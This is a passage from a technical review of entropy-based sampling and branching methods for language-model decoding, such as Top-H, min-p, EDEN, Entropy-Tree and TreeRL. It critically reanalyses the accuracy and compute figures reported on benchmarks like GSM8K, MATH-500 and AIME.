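Potraghloo and colleagues criticise min-p for applying the same cut-off to distributions that share a top probability but differ in overall confidence, as A and B do. They intend Top-H to encourage exploration when several tokens fit. But when only two tokens have any probability, Top-H keeps only one, because keeping both would leave the entropy unchanged and break the 40% limit. It also keeps only one when three, four or five equally likely tokens hold all the probability. Top-H therefore allows variety only when the distribution is broad, which suits choosing an adjective better than choosing between two methods of proof.

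Their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K show how the methods respond to temperature.

| Temperature | Top-p | Min-p | Top-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 67.9% | 48.9% | 76.4% |
| 1.5 | 23.8% | 58.0% | 70.5% |
| 2.0 | 2.7% | 13.7% | 39.4% |

Top-H has the highest accuracy in every row, and its lead is wide at a temperature of 2. But its accuracy there is about half its accuracy at a temperature of 1, so anyone who wants correct answers would not use the higher temperature. Min-p was more accurate at 1.5 than at 1.0. Extra randomness normally reduces accuracy, which suggests that something other than the sampler affected min-p's score. On the other two models, Top-H led min-p by 3.6 and 1.3 percentage points at a temperature of 1.

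Greedy decoding is missing from this comparison. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measured 79.8% for greedy decoding with the same model, higher than any score in the table, though their prompts may have differed. A rule that often keeps a single token will resemble greedy decoding, which could explain much of Top-H's advantage on mathematics.

Variety matters more in creative writing, where a single best answer rarely exists. Potraghloo and colleagues used GPT-4o as a judge on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. When they raised the temperature from 1 to 2 with the same Llama model, the win rate fell by 3.8 percentage points with Top-H and by 34.1 with top-p. They had chosen Top-H's 0.4 limit from 17 candidate values, using 50 AlpacaEval prompts and a similar judge, but they took one setting each for min-p and top-p from earlier work.

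### What happened when min-p's rivals got equal tuning

Tuning one method more than another can make it look better when it isn't. Suppose ten settings of a method are equally good, but each measured score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of the ten scores will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A rival method's score has no such upward bias if only one setting was tested.

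*Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) examined this problem in the evidence for min-p. The original researchers had reported that min-p gave better and more varied text than other samplers, and ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, selected their paper for an oral presentation. But when they tested with a language model as judge, they tried about twice as many settings for min-p as for top-p and about ten times as many as for sampling with temperature alone.

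Schaeffer and colleagues ran a new comparison on GSM8K with models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. They tried 31 temperatures, from 0 to 3, with six settings each for min-p, top-p and top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. For each N from 1 to 100, they drew N settings at random for each sampler and recorded the best score, repeating this 150 times. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others. After the original min-p researchers objected to the prompt format, Schaeffer and colleagues reran the experiment with another, and min-p came out ahead on only 2 of 12 models.

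They also reanalysed the original human ratings. The first version of the min-p paper had left out a third of the scores, which were for sampling with temperature alone. Of 12 tests of whether min-p beat another sampler on quality or variety, five were significant at the 5% level, but only one remained so after correcting for the number of tests. Min-p seemed to help at high temperatures, but all the samplers produced worse text there than at ordinary temperatures.

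The benchmark reanalysis covers one set of mathematics problems and does not test Top-H or EDT. But it sets the standard that a sampler with an entropy rule should be compared with ordinary sampling at its best temperature, with the same number of settings tried for each. The published comparisons of Top-H and EDT do not meet this standard.

### Less randomness, guidance and extra computation

Other researchers respond to high entropy by favoring the likelier tokens more strongly. *Spectral Logit Sculpting* (2025) keeps a short history of the model's logits, finds the dominant patterns in it, and uses them to sharpen the current distribution when uncertainty is high. Li et al. take the most likely token when confidence is very low. These methods do the opposite of what helped in the AIME experiment. Both approaches could be right for different models or tasks, because the better choice depends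 on whether the likelier tokens lead to better results, which entropy does not measure.

*Less is More* (2025) applies classifier-free guidance only at high-entropy tokens, which avoids most of the extra computation. This technique compares the model's predictions under the normal prompt and a contrasting one, then exaggerates the difference. A program could also pass uncertain tokens to a larger model. Unlike changing the temperature, this may supply knowledge that the smaller model lacks, but it would waste computation wherever the two models differ only in wording.

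*Entropy-Gated Latent Recursion* (EGLR; Bhattacharjee, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) gives the same model more computation instead. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers. At the roughly 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, EGLR reruns the top layers up to three times, stopping early if the probabilities settle. It then takes the most likely token, so at a temperature of zero the process involves no randomness. Repeating ten of a model's 36 layers this way adds less than 5% to the total computation.

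Accuracy on a single run improved only slightly. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct rose from 64.6% to 65.0% and the 7-billion-parameter version from 73.2% to 75.2%, even though Bhattacharjee and colleagues used the test scores to pick the best number of repeated layers. With ten repeated layers, the smaller model fell to 61.6%.

Larger gains came from running each model ten times, with a different number of repeated layers each time, and taking a majority vote. This raised the two models' accuracy to 69.2% and 77.8%, using about ten times the compute of one greedy answer. Much of that gain may come from voting, which can help with any source of varied answers. For the smaller model, at least one of the ten EGLR runs was correct on 81.2% of problems, slightly below the 83.4% for ten ordinary runs at different temperatures.

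## Branching at high-entropy positions compared with other search methods

Branching methods follow several paths and then choose among the results, unlike programs that use entropy only to adjust sampling along a single path. A fair test therefore compares branching methods with others that produce several texts but ignore entropy, such as beam search and majority voting.

### Three branching algorithms

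Li, Callanan and colleagues first described their method, now called Entropy-Gated Branching, in *Entropy-Aware Branching for Improved Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). It writes a solution one reasoning step at a time while keeping K partial solutions:

1. It generates a complete next step for each partial solution.
2. It finds the first position in the step where entropy exceeds a threshold. If there is none, the step stays as it is.
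3. Otherwise, it deletes everything from that position on and generates W versions of the rest of the step.
4. A process reward model scores the partial solutions, and the best K survive.

If the entropy threshold is zero, every step branches at its first token, which amounts to beam search over steps. If the threshold is higher than the entropy at every position, nothing branches and the K solutions are independent samples.

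Rolling back saves fewer tokens the earlier the branch point comes in a step. Suppose a step has 40 tokens and W is 4. Beam search generates four versions, or 160 tokens. Entropy-Gated Branching generates 40 tokens if no position exceeds the threshold and 120 if the first such position is halfway through. If that position is the first token, the method generates 200 tokens, more than beam search, unless it reuses the original step as one of the four versions.

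Most of the saving therefore has to come from steps that do not branch, which requires a high entropy threshold. If one in five positions exceeded the threshold, almost every 40-token step would contain at least one such position. Assuming that positions are independent, half of the steps would stay unbranched only if no more than about 1.7% of positions exceeded it.

EDEN, the method of Evans and colleagues, varies the number of branches and needs no reward model:

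1. Greedy decoding writes a complete answer, and its score becomes the minimum to beat.
2. At the end of each partial text, EDEN sets a width in proportion to H/log V and adds that many of the most likely next tokens, one per branch.
3. It discards a branch that could not reach the minimum score even if every remaining token had a probability of 1.
4. It keeps the highest-scoring partial texts, up to the maximum width, and repeats until they have all ended.
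5. It returns the text with the highest log-probability, adjusted for length.

The test in step 3 is lenient. Suppose the score is the average log-probability per token, the limit is 400 tokens, and the greedy answer has 200 tokens with an average surprise of 0.1 nats. The test then eliminates a rival only when its total surprise exceeds 40 nats, twice the greedy answer's total.

When the width is one, EDEN still extends every surviving text, giving each one continuation. If a 200-token text splits in two after 20 tokens, generating both versions takes 380 expansions (each adding one token to one partial text) instead of 200, even though only one position branched.

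This design also keeps the candidate texts varied. In ordinary beam search, several continuations of the highest-scoring text can displace all the other candidates, leaving a set of near-copies. In EDEN, each text that is kept adds just one continuation at most positions, so the texts rarely displace each other. The resulting variety could help EDEN even if entropy were a poor guide to where to branch.

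Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Tree*, grow a tree of sampled answers instead of searching for the most probable one:

1. Where entropy is below a threshold, the method samples one token as usual.
2. Where entropy is higher, it takes the most likely token and finds the largest attention weight, a measure of how strongly the model draws on an earlier token when processing this one. If that weight is low, it also samples as usual.
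3. If both values are high, it continues the text with each of the b most likely tokens.
4. It expands the shallowest branches first, stops branching when the tree has 20 leaves, and completes each leaf by sampling.

The attention filter is meant to prevent needless branching at words such as "the" and "it", where the model is unsure only about syntax. But a pronoun can depend heavily on the one noun it refers to, so a large attention weight may not show that a token matters to the argument.

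Wei and colleagues set both thresholds at the 80th percentile. If the two conditions were independent, one in 25 positions would pass both. If the tree split in two at each of these positions, it would reach its 20 leaves after about 125 tokens, and the rest of every answer would be sampled normally. In a long solution, the method would therefore mostly explore different ways to begin.

### How much entropy EDEN needs before it branches

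The main experiments used a maximum width of five and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. Evans and colleagues say in one place that the width is rounded down and in another that it is rounded to the nearest whole number. The paper links to no code that would show which version they ran. The table gives the entropy required for each width, with the effective number of options in brackets.

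| Width | Rounding down | Rounding to the nearest |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.7 nats (110) | 3.5 nats (34) |
| 3 | 7.1 nats (1,160) | 5.9 nats (358) |
| 5 | 11.8 nats (128,000) | 10.6 nats (39,500) |

These values are very high for reasoning text. In the sample of Qwen3-8B's solutions discussed earlier, only 20% of positions exceeded even 0.672 nats. Under either version, EDEN would keep only one option when choosing between two equally likely methods of proof, or even among 30 equally likely tokens.

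When EDEN opens a second branch, the two branches may cover little of the probability. If 120 tokens are equally likely, two branches cover less than 2% of it. EDEN's rule therefore responds mainly to very broad distributions, which are more typical of a sentence that could begin in many ways than of a choice between two strategies.

Such positions must still occur, because EDEN averaged well over 400 expansions per question even though answers were limited to 400 tokens. A few branches near the beginning could produce that many expansions, since the resulting texts usually continue to the end. If so, the total is weak evidence of how often entropy triggered a branch.

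The threshold may also depend on how much of the distribution the program has access to. Evans and colleagues simulated a commercial service that reveals only the 20 most likely tokens. If the program divides the entropy by log 20 instead of log V, it needs only 1.2 nats to add a second branch when it rounds down, or 0.9 when it rounds to the nearest whole number. The restricted version could therefore branch at positions where the full version would not. In the simulation, it beat greedy decoding and top-k sampling, and its accuracy approached that of the full version as the number of visible tokens increased.

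### Accuracy compared with beam search

Entropy-Gated Branching beats beam search with some models and loses to it with others.

| Model and benchmark | Entropy-Gated Branching | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 84.2% | 82.4% (beam search) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MATH-500 | 44.2% | 45.8% (beam search) |
| Qwen3-1.7B, AIME | 11.1% | 13.3% (majority voting) |

On the 500 problems of MATH-500, the gain with the larger model is nine problems and the loss with the smaller one is eight. Differences of this size would be common between two equally good methods tested on separate sets of 500 problems. Here both methods answered the same problems, which makes the comparison more precise by an amount that depends on how often they disagreed. On a 30-problem AIME set, the gap of 2.2 percentage points would be less than one problem.

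Li and colleagues report an average improvement over standard inference of 22.6% in the abstract but 18.4% in the text. Both figures are much larger than the differences from beam search in the table. Standard inference produces a single answer, so the improvement also includes the benefit of generating several solutions and choosing among them with a reward model.

The stronger claim is about speed. Li and colleagues report that the method runs 31% to 75% faster than beam search on the mathematics benchmarks. It therefore takes 25% to 69% of beam search's time if the figures describe time saved, or 57% to 76% if they describe the rate of work. Either saving would be useful even if the two methods were equally accurate. A saving also fits the algorithm's design, since steps without a high-entropy position need only one version.

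EDEN's main results come with 95% confidence intervals. The numbers in brackets are average expansions per question.

| Benchmark | Greedy | Majority of 5 | Beam search, width 3 | EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5% ± 2.4 | 78.7% ± 2.2 | 81.5% ± 2.2 (1,200) | 80.5% ± 2.2 (598) |
| MATH500 | 27.4% ± 3.8 | 30.8% ± 4.1 | 29.2% ± 4.0 (1,200) | 32.8% ± 4.0 (840) |
| HumanEval | 27.0% ± 7.1 | 19.6% ± 5.8 | 28.8% ± 7.1 (1,200) | 31.3% ± 7.4 (965) |
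| SciBench | 4.9% ± 1.7 | 4.1% ± 1.4 | 6.9% ± 1.8 (1,200) | 7.4% ± 2.0 (1,018) |

HumanEval consists of programming tasks and SciBench of college-level science problems. EDEN is clearly more accurate than greedy decoding on GSM8K, but its intervals overlap with those of beam search on every benchmark. It leads beam search by 3.6 points on MATH500, or 18 problems, and by about four programs on HumanEval. Since both methods answered the same problems, the MATH500 lead would be significant at the 5% level if they got different results on no more than about 84 of the 500.

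In a combined statistical analysis, Evans and colleagues estimate a 77% probability that EDEN is better than beam search overall. This is weak support, particularly because they ran each comparison only once. The probability is at least 96% against greedy decoding, best-of-n, majority voting and the sampling methods.

Some of these baselines are weak, however. Majority voting works for questions with a short final answer, but two correct programs are rarely identical, which may explain why voting did worse than greedy decoding on HumanEval. Greedy decoding and top-p sampling also have exactly the same accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. This would be surprising if top-p sampling had actually been random, so the two baselines may have shared a setting by mistake.

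The limit of 400 tokens makes the results harder to interpret. In the tests of Cautious Next Token Prediction described earlier, a larger Llama model averaged 290 tokens per MATH solution, so some solutions probably exceed 400. A method that prefers shorter answers could gain accuracy just by finishing within the limit. Evans and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000 for Mistral-7B because its answers were longer. With that limit, EDEN scored 47% on 100 GSM8K problems and beam search scored 46%, a difference of one problem.

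The EDEN experiments also included smaller models from two other families. With the 2-billion-parameter Granite, EDEN led beam search by four points on both mathematics benchmarks. With the 1-billion-parameter Gemma, the two methods tied on three benchmarks and EDEN led by one point on the fourth. Gemma and Granite have identical HumanEval scores under all six decoding methods, which suggests a copying error. No experiment used a model with more than 7 billion parameters, so the results provide little evidence about whether much stronger models would benefit.

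### Pass@k compared with independent samples

Wei and colleagues compared 20-leaf trees from Entropy-Tree with 20 independent samples, using three Qwen2.5 models and seven benchmarks. Entropy-Tree had higher pass@10 in 18 of the 21 comparisons and lower pass@10 in three. Its pass@20 was higher in 15, equal in four and lower in two. The table gives the average differences in percentage points.

| Model | Pass@10 | Pass@20 | Pass@20 without AIME |
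|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +2.3 | +3.7 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | +0.9 | +1.6 | +0.8 |

Two AIME sets with only 30 problems each have a large effect on these averages. The biggest gain, from 23.3% to 36.7% on AIME 2025 with the smallest model, comes from solving four more problems. On MATH-500, pass@20 rose from 80.6% to 83.4% with the smallest model and from 82.4% to 84.6% with the largest, but fell from 88.4% to 85.6% with the mid-sized model.

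With independent samples, the largest model also scored six points lower than the middle one on MATH-500. Larger models in the same family usually do better, so a problem with answer extraction or length limits may have affected some of the scores.

The gains on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, call for particular caution. Each question has four answer options, so 20 random guesses would include the right answer 99.7% of the time. Independent samples from the 7-billion-parameter model did so for only 78.8% of questions in GPQA-diamond, the hardest subset, because the model tends to repeat its answers. Entropy-Tree reached 83.8%, but any method that made the model's answers more varied could raise this score without improving its reasoning.

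Varied answers are more useful when a program can recognise the right one. Without such a program, the usual choice is majority voting, which a tree can distort. The tree gives each of the most likely tokens its own branch regardless of probability, so a token with 5% probability may receive as many leaves as one with 90%.

HN-decode, from *Think Twice Before You Write* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026), shows the importance of a checker most clearly and has much larger reported gains. It generates a complete answer, then restarts from two or three of the answer's most uncertain positions. At each restart, it writes the most likely token and samples the rest. It can repeat this on the new answers, up to 32 restarts. If the original answer already had the most likely token at that position, the restart begins with the same token, so a restart is not always a branch in the usual sense.

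HN-decode raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 84.2% to 99.6% on GSM8K and from 45.0% to 97.5% on 40 problems from the American Mathematics Competitions. In the earlier tests of Cautious Next Token Prediction, majority voting over 40 answers from the same model reached only 84.8% on GSM8K.

The near-perfect scores probably depend on checking the model's answers against the correct one. He and colleagues mention correctness checks on finished answers and count the restarts needed "before success". They also describe a stopping rule that doesn't need the correct answer and instead uses entropy after the end-of-reasoning marker. But this rule accepts an average entropy of up to 2.3 nats, the entropy of an even choice among ten tokens, which seems too lenient to filter out nearly every mistake. If the search stops when it finds the correct answer, its score is closer to pass@32 than to the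 accuracy of a single answer.

The search statistics are also inconsistent. He and colleagues report that 84.2% of GSM8K problems needed no restart and that correct answers appeared at an average depth of 0.997. If the original answer has depth 1, the average should be at least 1.15. If it has depth 0, the average cannot exceed about 0.5, because the maximum depth is three. These results are therefore not good evidence that restarting at high-entropy positions beats other ways of making repeated attempts.

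### Expansions, leaves, tokens and time

The studies measure computation in different units, and the choice of unit can change which method looks more efficient. For example, if each complete answer is 300 tokens long, a tree that doubles its branches every 25 tokens, up to a limit of 20, contains 4,275 tokens, compared with 6,000 for 20 independent answers. But if a graphics processor extends all the texts in parallel, both methods take 300 steps, so the tree may save little time.

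Wei and colleagues compare Entropy-Tree with independent sampling at an equal number of leaves. This gives independent sampling a larger token budget, which strengthens their comparison. However, Entropy-Tree has to access attention weights during generation, and they acknowledge that this can slow it down.

Some of EDEN's apparent saving in expansions over beam search may come from stopping when an answer ends. The count for beam search is 1,200 on every benchmark, exactly three texts times the 400-token limit, so it looks like the maximum possible number rather than a measured average. GSM8K answers are often much shorter than 400 tokens. At an average of 150 tokens, which the larger Llama model needed in the earlier tests, a three-text beam search that stopped when its answers ended would use about 450 expansions, fewer than EDEN's 598. A full count for EDEN should also include its initial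 greedy answer.

Answer length also complicates the claim that EDEN automatically searches more on harder tasks. EDEN averages 598 expansions on GSM8K and 840 on MATH500, or 40% more. But in the earlier tests, MATH solutions were nearly twice as long as GSM8K ones. If that ratio held here, EDEN used fewer expansions per token on the harder benchmark.

Two searches with the same number of expansions can take different amounts of time. Beam search always extends the same number of texts, which suits a graphics processor, whereas EDEN's number keeps changing. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that this makes parallel computation harder. They found that computing entropy takes little time compared with running the model, but that doesn't show how long a complete search takes.

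A method can also cost less money and still use a lot of computation. He et al. compared HN-decode on Llama-3.1-8B with OpenAI's GPT-5 on altered GSM8K problems. HN-decode cost about a tenth as much per question (0.05 cents against 0.52) but generated 8.5 times as many tokens. It was cheaper because small models have low prices, and the saving would shrink or disappear if both methods used the same model. HN-decode generated an average of 4,323 output tokens per question, enough for about 29 ordinary answers of 150 tokens each.

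The generator's token counts don't include the computation a reward model adds. In a small test, Evans and colleagues added a reward model with 7 billion parameters to EDEN. It was more than twice as large as the model writing the text, so processing a token with it would take more arithmetic than generating one, although the reward model can process many tokens at once.

### Separating entropy from search and selection

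The two forks from earlier show how much a verifier, such as a reward model, can help. At fork A, the two tokens are equally good, while at fork B the model strongly favours the worse one. Suppose the program makes two attempts and, when exactly one is right, the verifier picks the right one with some probability. The table gives the resulting accuracy.

| Fork and attempts | Verifier picks at random | Right 75% of the time | Always right |
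|---|---|---|---|
| A, two ordinary samples | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| A, one through each token | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| B, two ordinary samples | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| B, one through each token | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| B with success rates swapped, two ordinary samples | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| B with success rates swapped, one through each token | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

At fork A, the whole gain over a single answer comes from the verifier. At fork B, forcing both tokens raises accuracy from 0.26 to 0.50 even if the program then picks at random, and a perfect verifier adds another 0.34. When the likely token is the better one, forced branching makes the result worse however good the verifier is. A complete method's benchmark score combines all these cases.

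Results on MATH-500 suggest that reward models matter a great deal. Li and colleagues used a process reward model to guide beam search with Llama-3.2-1B and scored 45.8%. Evans and colleagues guided beam search by log-probability alone, with a model from the same family that is three times as large, and scored 29.2%. The studies also used different prompts and token limits, so the reward model may not explain the whole 17-point gap, but the gap is far larger than any difference between entropy-based branching and beam search in either study.

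The most informative comparison for Entropy-Gated Branching is with beam search guided by the same reward model, but the two methods differ in two ways. Entropy-Gated Branching skips some branches and moves others from the start of a step to a position inside it. The speed gain could come entirely from skipping, so a rule that branched at the start of every third step might save just as much time.

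EDEN also keeps up to five texts where beam search keeps three, discards some using the greedy answer's score, and allows texts to remain side by side. Evans and colleagues varied the maximum width of both methods on HumanEval, and EDEN was more accurate with fewer expansions throughout. Beam search's lower accuracy is therefore less likely to be due to one unlucky setting, but the other differences between the methods could still contribute to it.

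Even if branching at high-entropy tokens beats beam search in a fair comparison, another signal may work better. Evans and colleagues report that SEMIE, their method based on semantic entropy, consistently outperforms token-level adaptive branching, beam search and best-of-n when every method generates the same amount of text. SEMIE also branches into longer continuations instead of single tokens, so its advantage may not come from the entropy measure alone.

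Entropy-Tree forces different tokens at its branches, while independent samples may repeat the same token, so comparing the two tests branching and entropy together. Measuring what entropy adds requires keeping the search algorithm, the verifier and the number of branches fixed and changing only where the branches occur. Wei and colleagues and He and colleagues attempted this with random-position controls.

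## Tests of where to branch, and the effort lost on equivalent paths

The most detailed experiment that changes only where the branches start is in *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR*, by Yu, Jang and Yu.

### Five ways to place the same number of branches

Yu, Jang and Yu gave Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, problems from AIME 2026. Each trial worked as follows:

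1. The model wrote one complete answer, which all the strategies shared.
2. Each strategy chose four positions in that answer.
3. The model wrote four new continuations from each position, so every strategy ended up with 17 answers.
4. A strategy succeeded if at least one of its 17 answers was correct.

Two strategies ignored the model's uncertainty. One chose branching positions at random, and the other spaced them evenly. A third ranked reasoning steps by how much attention they received from later text and branched at the earliest four in the top fifth. The token-entropy strategy branched at the four tokens with the highest entropy. The sentence-entropy strategy averaged entropy over each sentence and branched at the start of the four sentences with the highest averages.

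| Branch points | Success rate | Successes in 150 trials | Variety of continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.0% | 15 | 0.080 |
| Token entropy | 12.0% | 18 | 0.107 |
| Even spacing | 13.3% | 20 | 0.085 |
| Attention | 14.7% | 22 | 0.087 |
| Sentence entropy | 17.3% | 26 | 0.105 |

The counts assume 30 problems, the usual number for one year of AIME, with five trials each, which makes every percentage correspond to a whole number of successes. Variety is the average distance in meaning between continuations from the same position, measured by a separate embedding model.

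Token entropy produced the most varied continuations but had a lower success rate than even spacing. This result doesn't support token entropy, but the difference is only two trials, which is too small to show that it is worse. Even sentence entropy's lead over token entropy is uncertain. If all 150 trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −3 to 13 percentage points. Comparing the strategies problem by problem could be more precise, because they were all tested on the same problems and started from the same answers, but Yu, Jang and Yu report only averages.

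The strategies may also have used different amounts of computation, since the experiment fixed the number of answers but not the number of tokens. A branch that starts 10% of the way through an answer requires about nine times as much new text as one that starts at 90%. The earlier branch can also avoid any mistake that appears between those two points in the original answer. The attention strategy favours early steps, which could explain some or all of its lead over even spacing.

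In a separate test on AIME 2025, Yu, Jang and Yu plotted success against the number of tokens. Trees with random branch points did better than independent answers, and trees with evenly spaced branch points did better still. Random placement is a weak control for an entropy rule, because even spacing is just as simple and seems to work better.

### Why high-entropy tokens make poor branch points together

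Yu, Jang and Yu attribute the weak result for token entropy to clustering. A difficult passage may contain several uncertain words close together, so the four highest-entropy tokens often come from the same part of the answer. The table gives distances as a share of the answer's length.

| | Random | Sentence entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance to the nearest other branch point | 15.7% | 13.0% | 10.6% |
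| Average distance between two branch points | 33.7% | 29.6% | 25.1% |
| Pairs less than 5% apart | 8.9% | 12.9% | 23.6% |
| Pairs less than 10% apart | 16.4% | 25.3% | 35.3% |

Four branch points form six pairs. When the points were chosen by token entropy, an average of 1.4 of those pairs were within 5% of the answer's length of each other, compared with 0.5 for random positions. The clustering is moderate, since two branch points were still a quarter of the answer apart on average.

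Clustering branch points can reduce the chance of success without changing the average number of useful continuations. Suppose the original answer contains a fatal mistake 30% of the way through, and any continuation that starts before the mistake succeeds 10% of the time. If 16 continuations are split evenly among branch points at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, four start early enough, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 34%. If all 16 start at one of those points, chosen at random, the average number that start early enough is still four. But three times out of four none of them can succeed, and the overall chance falls to 20%.

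Yu, Jang and Yu tested their diagnosis by requiring a minimum distance between branch points. The program still ranked tokens by entropy but skipped any token too close to one it had already chosen. A minimum distance of 5% of the answer's length raised the success rate from 12.0% (18 successes) to 14.0% (21), and a minimum of 10% raised it to 15.3% (23). The steady increase fits their diagnosis, but the numbers are too small to confirm it.

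Based on the remaining gap between 15.3% and 17.3%, which is three trials, they argue that sentence entropy also identifies more meaningful decisions. The gap may also arise because a branch at the start of a sentence can change the whole sentence, while a branch at an uncertain word has to fit the words before it. A fairer comparison would move each high-entropy token's branch point back to the start of its sentence.

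Clustering may also inflate the variety score for token entropy. The score compares blocks of text, each ending at the next branch point. If two branch points are a few words apart, the original answer's block is only those few words, but it is compared with complete continuations. Four of the ten comparisons at each branch point involve the original answer. Forcing the branch points apart lowered the score from 0.107 to 0.101, as expected if clustering inflates it, but this also meant choosing tokens with lower entropy, which could itself have lowered the score.

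The researchers then trained a model on the answers each strategy generated and tested it on MATH-500. Sentence entropy gave the highest average accuracy, 63.5%, compared with 61.5% for random positions and 61.3% for token entropy. With eight attempts per problem, however, random positions did almost as well as sentence entropy (81.6% and 81.7%), while token entropy scored lowest of the five strategies, at 80.3%.

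### A more favourable result from TreeRL

Hou, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *TreeRL*, found a clearer benefit from branching at uncertain tokens. Their search method, EPTree, first generates several independent answers, then adds branches at the most uncertain tokens in each, excluding those near the end. They tested it on 500 olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH benchmark, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model they had fine-tuned.

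| Method | Answers | Problems solved | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent answers | 16 | 52.4% | 19,858 |
| Tree, random branch points | 30 | 54.8% | 24,213 |
| Tree, uncertain branch points | 30 | 56.9% | 22,268 |
| Independent answers | 64 | 67.4% | 79,367 |
| Tree, random branch points | 136 | 70.0% | 89,452 |
| Tree, uncertain branch points | 136 | 71.0% | 77,768 |

In the larger test, EPTree solved about 18 more problems than independent sampling while generating 2% fewer tokens. Compared with random branch points, it solved 2.1 percentage points more problems with 8% fewer tokens in the smaller test, and 1.0 point more with 13% fewer tokens in the larger one. EPTree's choice of branch points therefore improved accuracy and reduced token use in both tests, but a tree with random branch points already had much of the advantage over independent sampling.

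Much of a tree's efficiency comes from reusing text. In the smaller test, each initial answer had two branch points with two continuations each, for five answers in total. If the branch points are spread evenly over the answer, an average continuation is half as long as a full answer, so the five answers take as much text as three independent ones. The tree should then produce 5/3, or 1.67, times as many answers per token as independent sampling, which matches the measured ratio. This saving depends on how early the branches start, not on the uncertainty at those positions.

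The shape of the tree mattered at least as much as the choice of tokens. Two other trees in the smaller test also branched at uncertain tokens, but they solved 54.4% and 58.6% of the problems, generating 20,537 and 21,895 tokens respectively. Hou and colleagues used these 500 problems to choose the tree shape for their training runs. Without a comparison with evenly spaced branch points, it is unclear how much of the gain over random placement required measuring uncertainty.

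Hou and colleagues use "entropy" to mean the surprise, −log p, of the token that the model wrote. Surprise equals entropy on average, but the two can differ greatly at a single position. If a model gives one token 99% and another 1%, the entropy is 0.056 nats. If it writes the unlikely token, the surprise is 4.6 nats, and EPTree would probably branch there. Since the branch starts just before that token, 99% of new continuations would replace it with the likely one. EPTree can therefore replace unlikely tokens at positions that an entropy threshold would skip, so its success is only indirect evidence for using entropy to choose where to branch.

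Starting from several answers may also have kept EPTree's branch points from clustering. In the smaller test it placed two branch points in each of six answers, whereas Yu, Jang and Yu placed four in one answer. Hou and colleagues found that their branch points were spread roughly uniformly over the length of the text, but this finding covers all the answers together, so the branch points within each answer could still be close together.

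EPTree also solved more problems than Monte Carlo tree search with the same inference budget, and its lead grew as the budget increased. Monte Carlo tree search did worse than even independent sampling. It builds answers in small steps and needs many rounds of generation, while EPTree needs only about two. But Hou and colleagues estimate that EPTree still takes about twice as long as independent sampling, because no branch can start until the initial answers are complete.

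### Different wording, same meaning

Branches that are spaced out can still repeat each other. Suppose a model gives "so", "thus", "hence" and "therefore" a probability of 25% each, then writes the same equation after any of them. The entropy is 1.39 nats, the same as for an even choice among four methods of proof. If 200 tokens remain, continuing from all four words takes 800 tokens instead of 200.

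The extra 600 tokens are still about as useful as three ordinary resamples from that position, as at fork A in the earlier example, because the texts may diverge later. But a program that detected the repetition after 20 tokens could drop three of the four texts and use the remaining 540 tokens where they would help more.

*Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (Song, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost to this kind of repetition. Its baselines include two existing search methods, REBASE and DORA. REBASE gives more continuations to partial solutions that a process reward model scores highly. DORA also groups similar solutions and divides its attempts among distinct lines of reasoning. DORA was more accurate than REBASE on MATH-500 with all 15 combinations of language model and reward model, by an average of 3.1 percentage points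 (68.8% against 65.7%). The methods may differ in other ways, so avoiding repetition may not explain the whole gain.

Another remedy, which takes almost no computation, is to keep a list of tokens at which the program never branches, however high the entropy. *TreeAdv* (Cao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) generates training data using a list of spaces, brackets and control symbols from LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. Unlike the attention filter in Entropy-Tree, the list requires no access to the model's internal weights.

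A list of tokens to exclude from branching works best for formatting, though even a bracket can begin one of several different expressions. Adding "so" and "thus" to the list would prevent some redundant branches, but it would also prevent branching where the model wrote "so" and could have written "but". A list can't separate these cases because it is checked only against the token the model wrote, not the alternatives.

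Cao and colleagues' full branching rule combines the list with an entropy threshold that falls from 1.4 to 1.0 nats, and it allows branches only after certain breaks in the text. They compared it with a simpler rule that ignored entropy and branched at line and paragraph breaks. The simpler rule led to smaller gains late in training. This supports the combination, but they did not test the list separately, so the comparison does not show how much redundant work the list prevents.

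TreeRL's success as a search method did not carry over to their training runs. Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 20.6% on ten benchmarks when trained with TreeRL's default settings, compared with 31.0% for ordinary reinforcement learning on independent answers and 31.7% for TreeAdv. TreeRL and TreeAdv also assign credit to parts of an answer differently, so the choice of branch points may not explain the gap between them.

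### The cost of measuring meaning

SEMIE, the method from Evans and colleagues, branches on semantic entropy. It samples continuations to estimate how much of the model's uncertainty concerns topics, strategies or lines of reasoning. In the example with four synonyms, it would put the continuations in one group and measure an entropy of zero.

Getting this information requires generating extra text. Ten 30-token continuations total 300 tokens, as many as a complete answer to a fairly short problem. A search can keep one continuation from each group and build on it, so it wastes only the duplicates. But when all ten mean the same thing, nine are duplicates, and the search can't detect this until it has generated them.

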